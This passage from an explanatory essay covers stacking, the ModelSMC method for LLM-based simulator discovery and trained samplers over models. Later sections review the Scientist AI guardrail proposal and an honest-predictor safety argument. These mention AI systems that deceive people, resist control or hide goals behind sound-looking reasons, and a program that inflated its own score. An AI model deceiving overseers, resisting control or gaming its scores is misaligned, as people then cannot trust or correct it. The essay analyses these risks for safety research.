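3. Combine the predictions of the fully fitted models using those weights.

Stacking combines the candidate models' probabilities separately at each data point, whereas posterior averaging combines their probabilities for the whole dataset. A stacked forecast can therefore score higher than any of the individual models.

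In Yao and colleagues' simplest example, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4, and the eight candidates have means of 1 to 8. All have a standard deviation of 1. As data accumulate, posterior averaging puts all its weight on the candidate with mean 3, which loses 0.08 nats per forecast compared with the truth. The best blend is roughly 60% of that candidate and 40% of the one with mean 4, and it loses only about 0.01 nats. Yao and colleagues found that stacking predicted better than posterior averaging at all but very small sample sizes.

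Even the best blend of models cannot reproduce a true distribution that is not a weighted sum of the candidates, a limitation that Yao and colleagues noted and Yoo (2018) repeats in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*. Here, a single model with an adjustable mean would do better than any blend. Yao and colleagues would prefer to build a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases, but this is often too much work.

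Duplicate candidates affect posterior averaging and stacking differently. With 15 data points, the candidate with mean 3 leads the one with mean 4 by 1.5 nats on average, or about 4.5 to 1. Five copies of the second candidate, each with the same prior weight as the first, would usually overturn that lead. When Yao and colleagues added copies, posterior averaging predicted worse and stacking did not change. A language model that writes the candidates may produce dozens of slightly different versions of one familiar mechanism. If every program gets equal prior weight, a mechanism's total prior probability grows in proportion to the number of versions the model writes.

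In a regression test with 15 weak predictors, each candidate used only one predictor, so all were wrong. Stacking gave the best forecasts at almost every sample size from 5 to 200. In a second version, one candidate contained all 15 predictors, and most methods identified that candidate in large samples. Posterior averaging did not, because of the default priors on the coefficients. Stacking was unstable in very small samples, and the leave-one-out scores were poor estimates when there were fewer than five data points per parameter.

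*A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) also reports that stacking can be more robust than posterior averaging, possibly because it uses cross-validation. But stacking weights are not probabilities that theories are true, as the example of the three ranges of coin bias showed. Stacking also does not protect against a proposer that has seen the data, because the memorising model would get a perfect leave-one-out score and therefore all the weight.

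### ModelSMC

In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, Stefan Wahl and colleagues present ModelSMC, which tries to draw scientific simulators from their posterior distribution instead of keeping only the best. It adapts sequential Monte Carlo, but each member of the population is a complete program instead of a set of parameter values. It typically works as follows:

1. Start with 50 copies of a simple simulator.
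2. If a few programs hold most of the weight, draw a new population of 50 with replacement, in proportion to the weights.
3. Keep each program unchanged with probability 80%. Otherwise, have a language model rewrite it after reading up to three of its ancestors and written feedback on them.
4. Run each new simulator thousands of times with parameters drawn from the prior, and use the results to learn an approximate likelihood. Average this over the parameters to estimate the evidence, which becomes the program's weight.
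5. Have the language model read the code and its results and write feedback for later rounds.

Fifteen rounds produce about 150 new programs.

The fourth step averages over the parameters separately for each observation and then multiplies the results. This suits recordings from different neurons, which can have different parameters, but it would lose information about a single system. For example, the unknown-bias coin would get the same score as the fair coin for any sequence of tosses, because the model would draw a new bias for each toss.

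In two of the three main tests, the system averages over draws from an approximate posterior, so each term needs a correction. The standard correction multiplies the term by the prior density divided by the posterior density. The printed formula inverts this ratio, which may be a misprint. If the code also inverts it, the score rewards the fine-tuned parameters that the Occam factor is supposed to penalise.

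Wahl and colleagues first tested the method without a language model, using 20 fixed candidates and data generated by one of them. The true candidate grew to about 80% of the population, which is the expected ceiling because each round replaces a fifth of the programs at random. This shows that the method can find the right model on a short list of clearly different candidates.

They then compared ModelSMC with FunSearch+, an evolutionary method, and with a single-program version of ModelSMC that always revises its latest program. The table gives the median log evidence of the best program over ten runs, and higher is better.

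| Task | FunSearch+ | ModelSMC | Single-program version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemic | 48,794 | 45,835 | 57,028 |
| Neuron recordings | −254.6 | −256.0 | −243.3 |
| Potassium regulation by the kidney | – | −42.9 | −36.5 |

Wahl and colleagues describe performance as comparable, but the single-program version had the highest median on all three tasks. On the neuron task, a population of five over 150 rounds also scored higher than a population of 150 over five rounds (−248.0 against −267.0), although the uncertainty intervals overlapped. These figures compare the best program from each run, so they test ModelSMC as a search, not whether averaging over its population predicts better than using the top program.

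The case for keeping a population rests more on what the programs had in common. For the kidney test, the researchers removed the hormone mechanism from a published simulator and asked ModelSMC to replace it, using 40 measurements. In every run, most of the weight went to feedback mechanisms close to the published one. For the neuron test, they asked it to improve the standard Hodgkin-Huxley model of electrical spikes, using ten recordings from mouse cortex. Programs that added a slow potassium current called the M-type current ranked first in nine of ten runs.

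Both findings are biologically reasonable, but all the runs used the same language model, which may have learned these mechanisms from its training text, so agreement between runs can come from the language model's biases as well as from the data. Of 1,445 usable neuron programs, 75% added the M-type current and no other channel.

### Counting the data more than once

Wahl and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, averages over the weighted population approach averages over the true posterior as the population grows. The theorem assumes that:

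- the language model can write every program that has any posterior probability;
- the weights have an upper limit;
- the new programs are independent of one another, given the resampled population;
- the system knows each program's exact evidence.

The weighting rule also assumes that the language model proposes programs with the same probabilities as the model prior, regardless of the data. Wahl and colleagues acknowledge that ModelSMC departs from these conditions. It learns its likelihoods from simulations, and if the language model never generates the right mechanism, ModelSMC can at best find the posterior over the programs the language model does generate.

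The feedback causes a more serious problem because it comes from the same data as the evidence. The correct weight is the program's evidence multiplied by its prior probability, divided by the probability that the language model would propose it after reading the feedback. ModelSMC omits this correction because it cannot calculate it. Suppose two mechanisms are initially equally plausible and the evidence favours one by 3 to 1, giving it a posterior probability of 75%. If feedback leads the language model to propose that mechanism three times as often as the other, and the system then applies the evidence weights as well, the odds become 9 to 1 and the probability 90%.

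Copying programs has a similar effect. After resampling, the number of copies already reflects the evidence, so a standard method resets the weights before adding new information. ModelSMC instead weights each copy by its full evidence again. In the same example, one resampling also turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, and another would make them 27 to 1. The published derivation includes the likelihood of the full dataset once per round. This gives the ordinary posterior if each round's program is independent of the last, but copying makes each program depend on the previous one.

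Wahl and colleagues interpret the lack of high-weight alternatives in the kidney test as a sign that the data ruled them out, but repeated use of the same 40 measurements could also have removed them.

### Training a sampler over models

A proposer can also learn to sample from the posterior itself. Let q(m) be the probability that it writes model m, and train it with the reward

log p(D|m) + log p(m) − log q(m)

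The average reward equals the mixture's log evidence minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and the posterior, so it is highest when q matches the posterior. The last term in the reward encourages variety. If the reward is the log evidence alone, as in the experiment by Karwowski and colleagues, the best strategy is to write only the top-scoring model.

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are meant to give the same result but use a different training rule. They build an object step by step and learn to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward. If each object can be built in only one way, training adjusts q and a constant Z until Z × q(m) equals the reward for every m. When the reward is p(D|m)p(m), q is then the posterior and Z is the mixture's evidence. Tristan Deleu and colleagues used GFlowNets in 2022 to sample Bayesian networks. For the six cells in the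 earlier causal example, a well-trained sampler with equal model priors would draw each direction of influence half the time, while a search for the maximum would have to pick one arbitrarily.

These methods have an important advantage over ModelSMC because the model prior appears explicitly in the reward. The target distribution stays the same however long the sampler learns from the data. If the prior covers all the memorising models fairly, none of them gets extra weight for being easy to find.

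Training can still fail to reach that distribution, because a sampler that learns only from its own proposals gets no signal about mechanisms it never proposes. Errors in the score also distort how often it samples each program. A program that inflates its log evidence by 9.2 nats, as one did in the likelihood-hacking experiment, should appear about 10,000 times too often relative to programs that are scored correctly.

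### The Scientist AI proposal

Averaging over explanations is also central to a proposal for safer AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems trained to pursue goals may deceive people or resist control. Its proposed alternative, the Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates causal theories and weights them by their posterior probabilities, and an inference machine averages over these theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The paper suggests GFlowNets as one way to build the inference machine.

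They want the system to keep several explanations because a confident mistake could be catastrophic. One intended use is a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. Suppose the risk of harm is 0.1% under a theory with a posterior probability of 90%, and 50% under a rival theory with a posterior probability of 10%. The weighted average risk is about 5.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the action. A guardrail that used only the leading theory would allow it.

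This protection depends on the rival theory keeping a realistic weight. If misspecification or repeated use of the data reduced its probability from 10% to 0.01%, the average risk would fall to about 0.1% and the guardrail would allow the action. Posterior probabilities tend to become extreme when every model is wrong, and this is a direct problem for the proposal.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that the design becomes safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct posterior probabilities. More computing power can reduce errors in approximating the posterior, but it does not correct a posterior that is misleading because of a poor prior or too little data.

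### An argument for an honest predictor

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the inference machine into a more formal design. "Honesty" here means that the predictor reports its best approximation to the posterior, whatever the effects of its answer. "Safety" concerns harm from goals the predictor might acquire in training, not whether its theories are right.

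The training data separate established facts from claims. For example, the system would record that an author wrote that a drug works, and treat whether the drug works as an unknown to infer. This should stop it from learning to repeat what people say. The model prior covers causal models written in language, mathematics or code, and the probability it assigns to a model falls exponentially with the length of the model's description.

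The accuracy argument assumes that this class contains a correct model, that the data become informative enough to identify what can be identified, and that training brings the predictor close to the posterior on the questions it will face. It follows that the predictor will rarely be confident when the posterior is not. This conclusion depends mostly on the last assumption, which is the hardest to satisfy in practice. Assuming that the class contains a correct model also guarantees less than it may seem to, because a correct model whose description is 10,000 bits longer than a rival's starts with a log prior about 6,900 nats lower.

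The safety argument begins with the rule that training must never reward a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. The fixed dataset and prior determine the objective. Bengio and colleagues then group possible predictors by their training loss and prove that, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group at the start of training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind a guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit.

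The proof is short once C exists, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 risky exchanges each. If the guardrail had an independent 1% chance of missing each danger, the chance of missing all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this number is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But real errors often share a cause. A predictor that fails to recognise gradual manipulation could miss most of the dangers because of that single flaw.

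They expect C to be small because nothing in training favours dangerous predictors. One objection is that a hidden goal could arise by accident inside the network and influence its answers while its stated reasons looked sound. They reply that sustained deception would be difficult because the predictor must express its reasoning as statements with consistent probabilities. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, because some of what the network represents may never appear in words.

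The paper acknowledges that it has not established that R is small for any specific danger, and that tests could refute such a claim but not certify it. It also separately assumes that the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail. It sets requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished method, and it reports no experiments with a working system. It also excludes honest mistakes due to insufficient data or computing power, which are the main concern when a scientist relies on an automated model search.

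### Where the search pressure goes

Sampling models in proportion to their evidence removes the pressure to produce a single winner. If researchers fix the candidates and their prior weights before seeing the data, and the scores are accurate, averaging also removes the bias from selection, and any remaining weakness comes from the candidate list and the prior. In an open-ended search, much of the pressure moves to the proposer, which determines the models available to sample. If programs have no explicit prior weights, the frequency with which the proposer generates each kind of model also sets the prior. When feedback from the data changes those frequencies, the data are counted twice, once in the prior and again in the evidence.

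In practice, the average may also differ little from the winner, as it often did in Large Language Bayes.

Splitting the data can turn what the proposer learns into a legitimate prior. The proposer trains on a first batch, D₁, without limit and is then frozen. Its probability of writing model m, q(m|D₁), is then a prior fixed before the second batch, D₂, is used. The system can draw programs from the frozen proposer and weight each by its conditional evidence, p(D₂|D₁, m). The mixture guarantee then applies to forecasts of D₂. An average over everything the proposer could write has a log loss at most −log q(m|D₁) higher than that of any model m. Memorising D₁ does not improve a program's score on D₂. Later rounds can use further batches, much as sequential Monte Carlo uses each new measurement when tracking a moving object.

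This would remove the double counting in ModelSMC, but each batch needs enough data to distinguish the candidates. The kidney test had only 40 measurements, from a study published in 1972. A language model may have been trained on text about that study, in which case even the second batch would not be new to it.
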